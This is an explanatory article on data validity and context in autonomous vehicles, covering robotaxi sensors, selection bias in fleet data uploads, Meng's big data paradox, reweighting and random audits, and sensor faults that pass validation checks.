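# Data validity and context in sensor-rich autonomous systems: why more data does not guarantee reliable inference

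## What do validity and context mean for sensor data?

Autonomous systems, such as driverless taxis, warehouse robots and survey drones, are machines that sense their surroundings and choose their own actions. Their cameras, laser scanners, radar and smaller instruments record far more data than any team of engineers can look at. People still use these recordings to infer where a vehicle was, how pedestrians tend to move at a crossing, or whether a new software version is safe enough to release. Data validity is the fitness of data for a stated inference in a stated setting, so a record can be valid for one use but not another. Context is the information a person or program needs to interpret a record correctly, such as the place, weather, sensor calibration, software version, task under way and the reason someone kept the record.

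### From sensor reading to steering command

Robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Much of the public detail about them comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo has an interest in making its hardware look good, but its descriptions are specific enough to trace how one vehicle uses sensor data to steer.

Cameras supply the colour and fine detail that the software needs to tell a red light from a green one or to read a sign. The newest Waymo vehicles carry 17-megapixel cameras with their own cleaning systems, because raindrops, road grime and ice can spoil the picture (Waymo, 2026). Lidar builds a three-dimensional cloud of points by timing the return of laser pulses. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists fog, heavy rain and heavy snow among lidar's weaknesses, and adds that the points can be too sparse to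 show small objects properly. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance, direction and speed, and microphones pick up sirens. These sensors can cover for one another. In Future Transport-News' *Waymo autonomous vehicles still depend on seeing the world clearly*, Simon Verghese, Waymo's director of sensors, says that cameras lose contrast in a dust storm while lidar may still detect objects beyond the dust, and that lidar loses range in dense fog while radar may still track the vehicle ahead. A lack of distant lidar points is therefore good evidence of an empty road on a clear day, but poor evidence in fog.

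The vehicle also has to work out where it is. Satellite positioning (GNSS, which includes GPS) gives an absolute position on the Earth. An inertial measurement unit, which contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, measures changes in motion, so it gives only a position relative to an earlier one. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) describes how it can bridge the gaps when satellite signals drop out. Between tall buildings, satellite signals often still arrive, but after reflecting off a wall, and the longer path corrupts the measurement. *Accurate Pedestrian Tracking in Urban Canyons* (2026) notes that positions on such streets are less accurate across the street than along it. This makes it harder for a car to determine which lane it is in.

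*GLIO2* (2026) reports results for a positioning system of the same name on a 320-second drive through such a street. Positions from satellite signals alone drifted to a total error of 38.9 metres. GLIO2 combined the raw satellite signals with lidar and inertial readings and reduced the error to about 2 metres. The satellite signals were poor evidence of position until they were combined with the other readings. But combining data does not guarantee accuracy. A rival system that also used satellite data was off by 12.9 metres on the same route. Waymo's vehicles do not rely on GPS for their precise location. According to Waymo (2020), they match live sensor readings against a detailed three-dimensional map that the company built beforehand.

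Software alters sensor readings before they affect a driving decision. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the early steps, in which one of the vehicle's chips copies raw readings into memory, handles sensor errors, merges successive camera frames to reduce noise and compresses the images with some loss. Sensor fusion then combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of the scene or of the system's own state. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one neural network fuses camera, lidar and radar inputs into a set of objects and a compact numerical description of the scene. Another network uses these to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the vehicle. A separate layer checks the path, and control software turns it into steering, braking and acceleration. Mistakes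 at one step affect the steps that follow. Pedestrians move more slowly than cyclists but can change direction more suddenly, so if the software mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, its forecast may be wrong even when the measured position is perfect.

One vehicle's sensors produce over 8 gigabits per second, or about 3.6 terabytes an hour, according to *TURBO* (Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues, 2025). *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) gives the same order of magnitude, several terabytes per driving hour depending on the sensors. A single camera taking ten frames a second at 1920 by 1280 pixels produces 590 megabits per second. A 17-megapixel frame holds about seven times as many pixels, so the newest vehicles may well produce more than 8 gigabits per second in total. 5G networks aim for an upload speed of 100 megabits per second, about an eightieth of that rate. Waymo's archive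 runs to exabytes, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). At 3.6 terabytes an hour, one exabyte is roughly 280,000 hours, or 32 years, of continuous driving.

### Three uses for one stream

The vehicle itself is the first to use the data, as live input. Waymo's vehicles make their driving decisions on board within milliseconds, according to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), and a reading loses its value for this purpose almost at once. Schafhalter and colleagues formalize this by setting the utility of a model's output to the model's accuracy if the output arrives before the deadline, and to zero if it arrives after.

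The data also become training material. Software that Waymo calls the Critic searches driving logs for poor or unusual behaviour. Engineers generate better alternatives to what the vehicle did, train the driving models on them and test the result in simulation before release. Ordinary miles are of little use for this. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) describes common scenarios as massively overrepresented in driving data and rare or dangerous ones as sparse. One remedy is to filter the data on board the vehicle. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) proposes a recorder that keeps only the segments its software rates as novel, uncertain or critical.

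The third use is as evidence of safety. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, about 271 million miles across five areas by the end of June 2026, and compares its crashes with a human benchmark. Ordinary miles matter here because the denominator of a crash rate must include all the driving. A filter that improves a training set would distort the crash rate if someone calculated it from only the clips the filter kept.

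Suppose a robotaxi is driving between office towers and comes to a junction where the traffic lights have failed and a police officer is waving cars through. It waits, then crosses correctly. The recorder keeps twenty seconds of sensor data because its filter rated the scene as novel. Someone might later use the clip to support any of these conclusions:

| Conclusion | Does the clip support it? | Reason |
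|---|---|---|
| The vehicle was in the left-hand lane | Only with help from lidar and the map | Reflections can throw the satellite position off by tens of metres |
| An officer's "go" signal looks like this | Yes, if the label is right | The images are sharp, and the position error has no bearing on them |
| That day's software handled this junction | Yes | The clip shows the outcome |
| Next month's software will handle it too | Not by replay alone | The other cars in a recording cannot react to a different move |
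| Officers direct traffic at one junction in a thousand | No | The filter kept the clip because the scene was unusual |

The data are identical in every row. The last row is an example of selection bias, which is error that arises because a case's chance of being recorded depends on the quantity being estimated. The row above it illustrates the difference between open-loop testing, which compares a system's outputs with a recording, and closed-loop testing, in which the system's actions affect what happens next. Waymo considers open-loop replay insufficient for this reason and relies on closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic responds to the system.

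### The setting of the inference

Since validity depends on the setting, engineers need a way to specify it. An operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. California's regulations list geographic area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day among these conditions. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) reproduces the domain that the state approved for the company in November 2025. That domain covers freeways and city streets, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog, but it excludes driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. A recording of a snow-covered street could therefore do very little to support an argument that the current California service is safe, though it could help Waymo train a later version of its system.

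Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions the data came from and those in which the system operates. It can happen even inside the permitted domain, for example when a service opens in a new city. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input unlike anything in the training or test data.

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, says that assurance provides confidence but no guarantee. It also asks developers to look for evidence against their system, and says that those who find none have probably not looked hard enough. The guide compares testing a model on its own training data to giving a student the answers with the exam paper, and testing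 it on unrelated data to examining a student of French in the history of art.

### Faulkner on context and on strong and weak data

In *Data, Data Everywhere* (2020), the British safety consultant Alastair Faulkner argued that safety engineers had been treating data as an afterthought. The argument opens with a thought experiment in which engineers have planned a safety function as two independent channels of different design, so that one fault cannot defeat both. At the last minute, someone proposes replacing them with a database on generic hardware, and claims that hardware and software failures will not affect safety because the database contains all the behaviour. An assessor would then have to determine where the two independent channels are, and the standards of the time gave little help with that. Faulkner concludes that data are a component of the system in their own right and deserve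 the same scrutiny as hardware and software.

Faulkner argues that data are valid only in a defined set of contexts. Context here means any information that characterises the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between users, applications, systems and their environment. Each party sees only part of it. Ready availability does not qualify data for use in a safety system. The same data path may also feed several systems, and a given error might cause only one of them to fail. This explains the claim that data quality measures alone cannot assure safety, since they grade the content of a data store, but the harm from an error also depends on what the receiving system does with it. Dstl makes a similar point about machine learning, that a data set relevant to one application may be irrelevant to another, however much assurance comes with it.

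Faulkner also distinguishes strong data from weak data, using terms from an earlier article on machine learning and behavioural economics. Strong data, such as a sensor record or a medical record, are finite in volume and very specific. Weak data are typically fuzzy and ambiguous, and often come from vast sources through data analytics. According to Faulkner, high-integrity safety systems need strong contexts and depend on strong data.

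*Data, Data Everywhere* is a short essay without measurements, and its distinction between strong and weak data fits a robotaxi awkwardly. A satellite reading is very specific, yet on the *GLIO2* route, such readings alone put the vehicle almost 39 metres from its true position. A single lidar return is strong data by Faulkner's description, but exabytes of archived data labelled by software look much more like weak data. The distinction works better for classifying uses of data than types of data.

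An opposing view is that a large enough model can work out the context for itself. Waymo says that its move to fewer, larger models lets the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. This is plausible for context that leaves a trace in the recording, such as rain, darkness and the type of road, which camera images show without labels. It is much less plausible for facts that leave no trace. For example, more images would not reveal that a filter had discarded the thousand dull clips recorded before a given clip.

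### What makes training data sufficient

*Sufficiency of training data*, guidance from the University of York by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, lists four properties that a developer can check.

- Relevant data match the intended domain. A set containing only German road signs fails this test for a system meant for British roads.
- Complete data cover the domain with suitable combinations of features. The authors' example of a failure is a set of animal pictures in which the kind of animal goes together with the background. If every wolf stands in snow, a model may learn to recognise snow.
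- Balanced data have a suitable spread of features within the set, such as enough samples in each class. A set with a million cars and forty wheelchair users has an obvious problem.
- Accurate data reflect the domain without undue distortion from sensor error, wrong labels or faulty collection software.

Only balance concerns the data set itself. Judging the other three properties requires knowing where the system will run and what was actually in front of the sensor, so a team cannot establish them by analysing the files alone, however many it has. A developer who adds rare cases until each class has plenty of samples improves the training set, but it no longer shows how often those cases occur on the road. The York guidance applies the same properties to the data for verifying a finished model, where the developer has to decide whether to test the rare cases or estimate how the system will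 perform on an average day.

A large dataset can mislead in four ways. The readings may be invalid, as with the reflected satellite signals, and recording for longer on the same street mostly adds more invalid readings. The context may be missing, so nobody can tell which software version or calibration produced a reading. The sample may be skewed or repetitive. Phoenix supplied about a third of Waymo's published driverless miles and Atlanta about 3 per cent, so the total is weaker evidence about Atlanta than its size suggests. Finally, the streets, traffic or software may have changed since the recording, so even accurate data can be out of date.

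## Why can a larger dataset give a more confident wrong answer?

The margin of error on an average normally shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times the data halves it. That rule assumes the observations were selected at random, which recordings from vehicle fleets are not. Under selection bias, the margin of error still shrinks as the data grow, but the average converges on the wrong value.

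### The error of an average

Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) gives an exact formula for this error. The formula applies to a population of N cases, such as every braking event in a fleet over one year. For each case, G is 1 if the software misperceived the scene and 0 if it did not, so the average of G is the misperception rate. R is 1 if the company holds a record of the case and 0 if it does not, so the average of R is f, the fraction recorded.

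1. The average over the recorded cases is the sum of R × G divided by the sum of R, since unrecorded cases add nothing to either sum. Dividing top and bottom by N gives mean(RG) / f.
2. The error is this figure minus the true average: mean(RG) / f − mean(G), or [mean(RG) − f × mean(G)] / f. The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which measures how far they vary together.
3. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. Call the standard deviation of G σ. Since R is always 0 or 1 and averages f, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)).
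4. Substituting gives ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f, which simplifies to:

**error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ**

Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. If every case has the same value, σ is zero and one record is enough. If the company records every case, f is 1 and the error disappears. Otherwise, the error depends heavily on ρ, the correlation between being recorded and the outcome, which measures selection bias. The formula is algebraic and holds for any method of selection, provided the recorded values are correct.

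Under simple random sampling, ρ is typically about 1/√(N − 1) in size, or 0.0001 for a population of 100 million. It shrinks as the population grows, so pollsters can normally ignore population size. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred. Without random selection, ρ need not be this small. If ρ stays fixed as the population grows, the error grows with √N relative to that of a random sample of the same size, which Meng calls the law of large populations. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies the same result to machine-learning data and concludes that more data cannot make up for biased sampling.

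The effective sample size is the number of independent random observations that would be as informative as the data in hand. To find it, set the squared error of the biased sample equal to the average squared error of a random sample of size n*, which is σ²/n* when n* is a small part of the population. This gives σ²/n* = ρ² × ((1 − f)/f) × σ². The σ² cancels, leaving:

**n\* = f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²**

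The number of records matters here only as a fraction of the population. Halving the correlation quadruples the effective sample size.

### What 2.3 million poll answers were worth

Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough guess, all the polls in the weeks before the vote together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. That is as many as 2,300 surveys of 1,000 people each, as Meng notes in *Big Data and Small Surveys*. To estimate ρ, Meng compared the actual results in each state with the answers to a large online survey of 64,600 people. The correlation averaged about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump and was close to zero for supporting Hillary Clinton. With Trump's ρ of −0.005 and f at 0.01, the effective sample size is 1/99 × 40,000, or about 404.

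In a tied race, a correlation of −0.005 would arise if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answered the polls. The combined polls would then show Trump at 47.5%, with an apparent margin of error of about 0.07 percentage points, which excludes the true 50%. A 5-point margin, the margin for 400 random voters, would include it. Meng named this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people surer of a wrong answer.

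The figure of 400 is more an illustration than a measurement, because it combines a guess about the number of poll answers with a correlation from a single survey. The pattern across states is better evidence. If selection bias is constant, a state's error relative to random sampling should rise with the square root of its number of voters, giving a slope of 0.5 on a logarithmic plot. Meng found a slope of 0.44 for Trump, with a standard error of 0.09. For Clinton, the slope was 0.15 with a standard error of 0.16, so the true slope could easily be zero.

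The bias was still there eight years later. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis on a 60,000-person survey from 2024 and found a correlation of −0.0030 for Trump after adjusting for turnout, even though the survey's organisers had already matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Texas had 4,222 respondents and Wyoming had 88, but their effective sample sizes were 19 and 17, so the extra 4,000 people in Texas added almost nothing.

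Health surveys have had the same problem. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined a survey run through Facebook that collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. Its effective sample size in April was below 10, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). A poll of just 1,000 people came close to the official figures. Its organisers had given tablets to respondents without internet access.

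Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, objected to this analysis in *Big data, big problems*. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but said they had designed it to detect changes over time and differences between places. A bias that stays constant cancels out of such comparisons. They calculated that ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did would take nearly 4,000 random respondents on one of the survey's worst dates and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. They also objected that the formula ignores false or mistaken answers.

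Their objection is right, and it agrees with Meng's own view that data quality always depends on the purpose. A fleet operator could use a biased set of uploads to see whether hard braking became more common from February to March, as long as the uploads were selected the same way in both months. A software update that changed what the vehicles upload would invalidate the comparison.

### Ten million records and an estimate of zero

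Suppose a fleet brakes for pedestrians 100 million times in a year, and the software misperceives the pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 events. The vehicles upload 10% of the events, but the upload trigger (the rule that decides what to send) misses every misperception. Engineers check all 10 million uploaded records, find no misperceptions and estimate a rate of zero.

The error is −0.001. The standard deviation of the outcome is √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 0.0316, and √((1 − f)/f) is √(0.9/0.1), or 3. The correlation is therefore −0.001 / (3 × 0.0316), or about −0.0105, which is about 100 times the typical size under random sampling. The effective sample size is (1/9) / 0.0105², or about 1,000, so the 10 million records give about the same accuracy as 1,000 randomly sampled ones.

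Estimates from a random sample of 1,000 events and from 10 million clean records have the same average squared error, but the larger dataset would mislead an analyst more. The random sample would contain one misperception on average, and none about 37% of the time. An analyst who found none would put the upper end of a 95% confidence interval at about 3 in 1,000, so the interval would include the true rate of 1 in 1,000. The same calculation on the 10 million clean records gives an upper end of about 3 in 10 million, which is less than 1/3,000 of the true rate.

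Uploading more events with the same trigger makes this worse. With 50 million records, the estimate is still zero and the effective sample size is still about 1,000, but the upper limit falls by another factor of five. Even if the fleet uploaded all 99.9 million events that the software perceived correctly, the estimate would still be zero, and the correlation would be exactly −1.

A trigger that misses every failure is an extreme case. Here is how the same 10 million uploads would perform under other triggers:

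| Share of misperceived events uploaded | Misperceptions among the 10 million records | Estimated rate | Worth in random records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Zero | About 1,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 | About 4,000 |
| 10%, with all uploads chosen at random | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 10 million |
| 50% | 50,000 | 1 in 200 | About 60 |

The trigger in the last row collects the most failures for training, but it is the worst of the four for estimating the failure rate.

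### How upload triggers choose

Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection*, define a trigger as a function that returns true or false for the vehicle's current situation, which includes the surrounding scene and internal signals such as speed. A trigger combines simple conditions, for example that the detector detects more than five people and the vehicle is moving slowly. A fleet that collects data this way could miss its own failures, because a trigger that requires a detected person cannot fire for a person the detector overlooked.

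*From Big Data to Fast Data* describes other kinds of trigger. Some use raw signals, such as a crash recorder that starts when a reading passes a threshold, and others use the meaning of a scene, such as the objects in it. Error-based triggers fire when behaviour differs from what the system expected. In shadow mode, for example, software makes predictions without controlling the vehicle, and a recording starts when those predictions disagree with what happens. These triggers tend to collect too many failures, as in the last row of the table. Other triggers compare a new scene with the existing dataset and favour whatever the dataset lacks. Their selection changes as the dataset grows, so a monthly trend in the uploads may reflect only what the dataset already contains.

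In one design, described in Karpathy's Tesla patent *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (2025), engineers collect perhaps 100 to 1,000 examples of something they want more of, such as tyres lying in the road, and train a small classifier to recognise it. They then send the classifier to the vehicles over the air. It uses the output of an intermediate layer of the neural network that the vehicle already uses for driving, so it does not have to analyse the camera image from scratch. The vehicle uploads the data if the classifier's score passes a threshold and other conditions hold, which can include location, time of day and whether the driver recently switched off an automated feature.

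This saves computing power, but the trigger can miss the same things the driving network misses. If the network processes a snow-covered tyre in the same way as a lump of snow, the classifier cannot tell them apart. According to the patent, a classifier may also miss an object seen from an awkward angle. To address this, the server instructs every vehicle near a known location to upload data regardless of the score. That works only where enough other vehicles have already reported something.

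Even sensible limits on uploads affect the sample. In one of the patent's examples, a vehicle captures data at most once every 30 minutes, and only after 20 minutes of driving. This reduces duplicates, but a car that passes six obstructions in half an hour contributes no more than a car that passes one, and a 15-minute trip contributes nothing. According to the patent, the data can include both training and validation data, so the same skew can affect tests of the software.

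A large fleet may run many triggers at once. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported that Tesla had 221 in 2021. Data may also be selected again after recording. Niu and Gaikaiwari's *Systems and techniques for prioritizing collection and offload of autonomous vehicle data* (2025), a patent from GM's former robotaxi business, covers a system that sends triggers to vehicles from a central server and ranks the data for transfer. Unless someone logs all these decisions, nobody can later calculate the chance that a given event reached the archive.

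The best public evidence of selection in a real fleet comes from an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The regulator reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla largely received crash data only when an airbag or similar explosive-driven device had fired. Airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that American police reported in 2021. To send the data, the car also needed a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna. The airbag rule leaves out mild crashes, and antenna damage probably leaves out some of the most violent ones. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no data over its data link.

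Tesla's published safety figures usually report miles per deployment of such a device, so the missing mild crashes do not bias that statistic, though they would bias an estimate of all crashes. Lost connections could bias both the statistic and the estimate.

### Six million frames from ten thousand clips

Repetition is a separate problem that can arise even when a fleet's clips are a random sample. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 random clips of 600 frames each, or 6 million frames, and someone wants to know what proportion of the frames show a wet road. If the first frame of a clip shows a wet road, the other 599 almost certainly do too.

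The cost of this repetition follows from the variance of a clip's average. Let each clip have m frames, let each frame have variance σ², and let any two frames in the same clip have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the frames has m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair of different frames. The total is mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)r). Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average, which is σ²/m × (1 + (m − 1)r). Independent frames would give σ²/m, so repetition multiplies the variance by:

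**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r**

With 600 frames per clip and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 599 × 0.9, or about 540. The 6 million frames are therefore equivalent to about 11,100 independent ones, slightly more than the number of clips. Longer clips would hardly help, because 10,000 clips of any length are equivalent to at most 10,000/0.9, or about 11,111, independent frames. Doubling the number of independent clips would double the effective sample size.

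The formula is a simplification because it uses the same correlation for every pair of frames, although neighbouring frames resemble each other more than frames a minute apart. Clips from one vehicle may also resemble each other, because it often drives the same streets. Suppose the 10,000 clips came from 100 vehicles, with 100 clips each, and the averages of any two clips from the same vehicle had a correlation of 0.1. The further design effect would be 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, and the 6 million frames would be equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. The same reasoning applies to successive safe trips by one vehicle and to sensors that share a source of error.

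An archive of randomly chosen clips gives the right proportion of wet roads on average, even if the clips are repetitive. Repetition increases the true uncertainty, though, so an analyst who treats every frame as independent will be too confident in the estimate. If a trigger that favours rain selected the clips, the estimate will be biased however many independent clips the archive holds.

Selection bias is also harder to detect than similarity between frames. An analyst can use the archive to measure how much the frames in a clip resemble each other, estimate r, and widen the margin of error accordingly. But the analyst cannot estimate the correlation behind selection bias from the archive, because every case in it has R equal to 1 and there are no unrecorded cases for comparison. The term "effective sample size" can hide this difference. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*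 (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) points out that the traditional version, developed by the statistician Leslie Kish, accounts for the extra variance from unequal weights but not for any remaining selection bias. A data team can therefore report an effective sample size in the millions for an archive where Meng's formula would give 1,000.

### Reweighting and random audits

Analysts can often correct selection bias if they know how the selection worked. The standard method weights each record by one divided by its probability of selection. Suppose that 20 million of the fleet's 100 million braking events happen at night, and that the software misperceives 3 in 1,000 at night and 1 in 2,000 by day. The overall rate is again 1 in 1,000. The vehicles upload a random 40% of night events and a random 2.5% of daytime events, which makes 10 million records. These contain 24,000 night misperceptions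 and 1,000 daytime ones, so the unweighted estimate is 2.5 in 1,000.

Weighting each night record by 2.5 and each daytime record by 40 gives 60,000 night misperceptions and 40,000 daytime ones, which produces the correct rate. This loses some precision because the relatively few daytime records are weighted so heavily. By Kish's formula, the 10 million records give the same precision as about 3.1 million equally weighted ones. That is still a very large sample, and the weighted estimate is much more accurate than the unweighted one.

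Kawano and colleagues describe an alternative in which analysts model how the outcome depends on known features such as light and weather, then apply the model to the whole population. "Doubly robust" methods combine such a model with weights, and can remove the bias if either one is right. Fleet operators have an advantage over pollsters, who can only guess why someone hung up, because a company writes its own triggers and can log the probability that each one would select an event. The vehicles can also keep simple counts of everything they did, including the events they never uploaded.

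Reweighting fails completely if some kinds of events have no chance of being selected. In the original fleet example, there are no misperceived records to weight. Reweighting also fails if selection depends on something that nobody recorded. Weighting for night and day would not help if, among night events, the trigger was still more likely to record pedestrians who were easy to see. Meng warns that when analysts have to estimate the selection probabilities, weighting often reduces the error but is very unlikely to bring it down to the level of random sampling. If they underestimate a small probability, a handful of records can dominate the result.

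Another option is to reuse a correction from an earlier case where the true result is known. Chooi used the average correlation from the 2016 election to adjust the 2024 survey, which cut the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 percentage points to 5. The correction worked because the bias had hardly changed, and Chooi cautions that it might not work in future elections. Fleet operators should be even more cautious, since they can replace their triggers overnight, which could change the bias.

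A random audit is safer. Each vehicle could upload a random 1 in every 1,000 braking events, whether or not they met a trigger condition. That would add 100,000 records to the fleet's 10 million, an increase of 1%. The audit sample would contain about 100 misperceptions, and the estimated rate would usually fall between 0.8 and 1.2 in 1,000. The 10 million triggered records would still be useful for training. They also cover every event in their tenth of the total, so an analyst could audit only the other 90 million events and combine the two rates, weighting each by its share of all events.

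This trust in a small sample is justified only if the sample stays random. Meng compares a 1% random survey in which only 60% of people respond with a non-random dataset that covers 80% of the population. If people are missing from both for similar reasons, the large dataset is better. It would become worse only if its correlation were more than about 26 times the survey's. For a fleet that uploads only 10% of events, the same calculation gives a factor of about 4. An audit that loses 40% of its records to weak mobile signals and broken antennas would therefore still be better than the triggered data in many cases, but its advantage would be much smaller than its random design suggests.

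Audits have other limits. If misperceptions occurred once in 10 million events, an audit of 100,000 would probably contain none. Somebody also has to judge each record correctly, and if the software that misperceived the pedestrian also labels the audit clips, it may well repeat the mistake. Finally, a random sample of braking events excludes cases where the software fails to detect a pedestrian and the vehicle drives on. Catching these failures would require sampling random moments of driving, and far fewer of those would have a pedestrian in view.

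## How does faulty sensor data pass for good data?

Even a perfectly random sample gives a wrong answer if the recorded values are wrong. Engineers therefore check sensor readings before the vehicle acts on them, looking for signs of trouble such as a missing value, an impossible jump or a disagreement with another sensor. Faulty readings can pass all of these checks if they are plausible and consistent.

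Here are the main kinds of fault, roughly from the easiest to detect to the hardest:

| Fault | What happens | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Readings stop arriving | The gap itself |
| Frozen value | The sensor repeats an old reading | A lack of change while the vehicle moves |
| Timing error | Readings arrive late or carry the wrong time | Position errors that grow with speed |
| Degradation | Glare, fog or dirt hides part of the scene | Low contrast or few lidar returns, though an empty road can look similar |
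| Miscalibration | Software assumes the wrong angle, position or scale for a sensor | Position errors that grow with distance |
| Bias | Every reading is off by the same amount | Comparison with an independent source |
| Drift | The error grows slowly | Comparison with an independent source over a long period |
| Deliberate falsification | Someone supplies readings designed to look right | Possibly nothing in the readings |

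The order is approximate because size matters too. Software will notice a 50-metre bias sooner than a slight loss of contrast.

Some faults are invisible in the conditions where engineers test for them. If a camera's timestamps are wrong by 0.1 seconds, stationary objects appear 3 metres out of place when the car is moving at 30 metres per second, but the error has no effect when the car is parked. A lidar that points one degree away from its assumed direction misplaces an object 10 metres away by only 17 centimetres. At 100 metres, the error is 1.7 metres, or about half a lane.

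### Checks on a single sensor

The simplest check compares each reading with fixed limits. A road car cannot travel at 900 km/h or move 50 metres in a tenth of a second, so software can discard such readings without knowing anything else about the scene. The limits have to be wide enough to allow rare events such as emergency braking, and any error that stays inside them passes. A frozen sensor passes because its last reading was realistic and its rate of change is zero. Engineers can add a test for readings that change too little, because a working sensor normally shows some noise. This test can raise false alarms when the vehicle is standing still, and it can miss a sensor whose moving part has jammed while its electronics still add noise.

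Many sensors send status information, such as their temperature, supply voltage, self-test result and a counter that reveals missing messages. A flag based on a self-test covers only what the test examines, so a lidar with mud on its window may pass every electrical test. Flags can also get lost between programs. If one program averages ten readings, three of which carry a warning, and passes on only the average, the next program receives no warning.

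### Checks against predictions and other sensors

Navigation software commonly uses a filter, which keeps a running estimate of the vehicle's position and motion. In each cycle, the filter predicts the next reading, compares the prediction with the actual reading and moves its estimate part of the way towards that reading. The gap between the two is called the innovation. The filter also calculates how large the gap should normally be, from the variance of the prediction, P, and the variance of the sensor's error, R. A common rule is to reject a reading if:

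**|innovation| > 3 × √(P + R)**

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a healthy sensor breaks this limit about once in 370 readings.

The test catches sudden faults but is bad at catching slow ones, because the filter follows the faulty sensor. Suppose the test rejects any reading more than 1.5 metres from the filter's prediction, and the filter closes a tenth of that gap at each accepted reading. A sudden error of 10 metres fails the test. But if the sensor drifts by 1 centimetre per reading, the gap grows only until a tenth of it equals 1 centimetre, so it settles at about 10 centimetres, far below the limit. After 1,000 readings the sensor is wrong by 10 metres and the filter's estimate by about 9.9 metres, but the test has found no fault. If the sensor then recovered, the filter would reject its correct readings, because they would be almost 10 metres from the prediction.

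Another check is to compare several sensors that measure the same thing. If two sensors disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. With three, software can vote, either by discarding the odd one out or by taking the middle value. The middle of 4, 4 and 15 degrees is 4, even if the two sensors that read 4 are broken.

Healthy sensors never agree exactly, so these comparisons need a threshold. Aircraft use small vanes to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On a Boeing 737-800, pilots see an alert when the left and right readings differ by more than 10 degrees for at least ten seconds, according to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*. For airspeed, the limits are 5 knots and five seconds.

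Smaller faults can persist unnoticed. In February 2018, a Transavia France 737 showed alerts for angle of attack, airspeed and altitude, and investigators later found damaged gears inside one of its sensors. AeroInside's *Transavia France B738 at Paris on Feb 8th 2018* quotes their conclusion that the difference between the readings on the two sides had probably been too small to trigger an alert until it grew the day before.

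Satellite navigation receivers can cross-check their signals using a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. A receiver has to calculate four unknowns, which are its three position coordinates and its clock error. Four satellites provide four equations, which normally have an exact solution even if one signal is badly wrong. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can detect an inconsistency, and with a sixth, it can identify the faulty signal and exclude it.

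The receiver also calculates a protection level, a distance that the position error should almost never exceed without an alarm. If this distance is too large for the planned manoeuvre, the crew should not rely on the satellite position, even if it happens to be accurate. The basic method assumes that at most one satellite signal is faulty at a time. This is reasonable in open sky, but between tall buildings several reflected signals may be roughly consistent with the same wrong position.

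### Why a hundred sensors may be worth fewer than three

Cross-checks and averages work best when sensors fail independently. Suppose several sensors measure the distance to a wall. Each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, and all share a further error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, perhaps because someone calibrated them with the same faulty tool. Variances add, so one sensor's total error has a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5 metres.

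Averaging n sensors divides the independent variance by n but leaves the shared variance unchanged:

**error of the average = √(0.3² + 0.4²/n)**

For 100 sensors, this is √(0.09 + 0.0016), or about 0.30 metres. A filter that treats all the errors as independent divides 0.5 by √100 and reports 0.05 metres. Its 95% range of about ±0.1 metres would contain the true distance only about a quarter of the time.

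The design effect formula used for repeated video frames gives the same result. The correlation between any two sensors is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36, so the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.36, or about 36.6. The 100 sensors are therefore equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and adding more sensors could not raise this number above 2.8.

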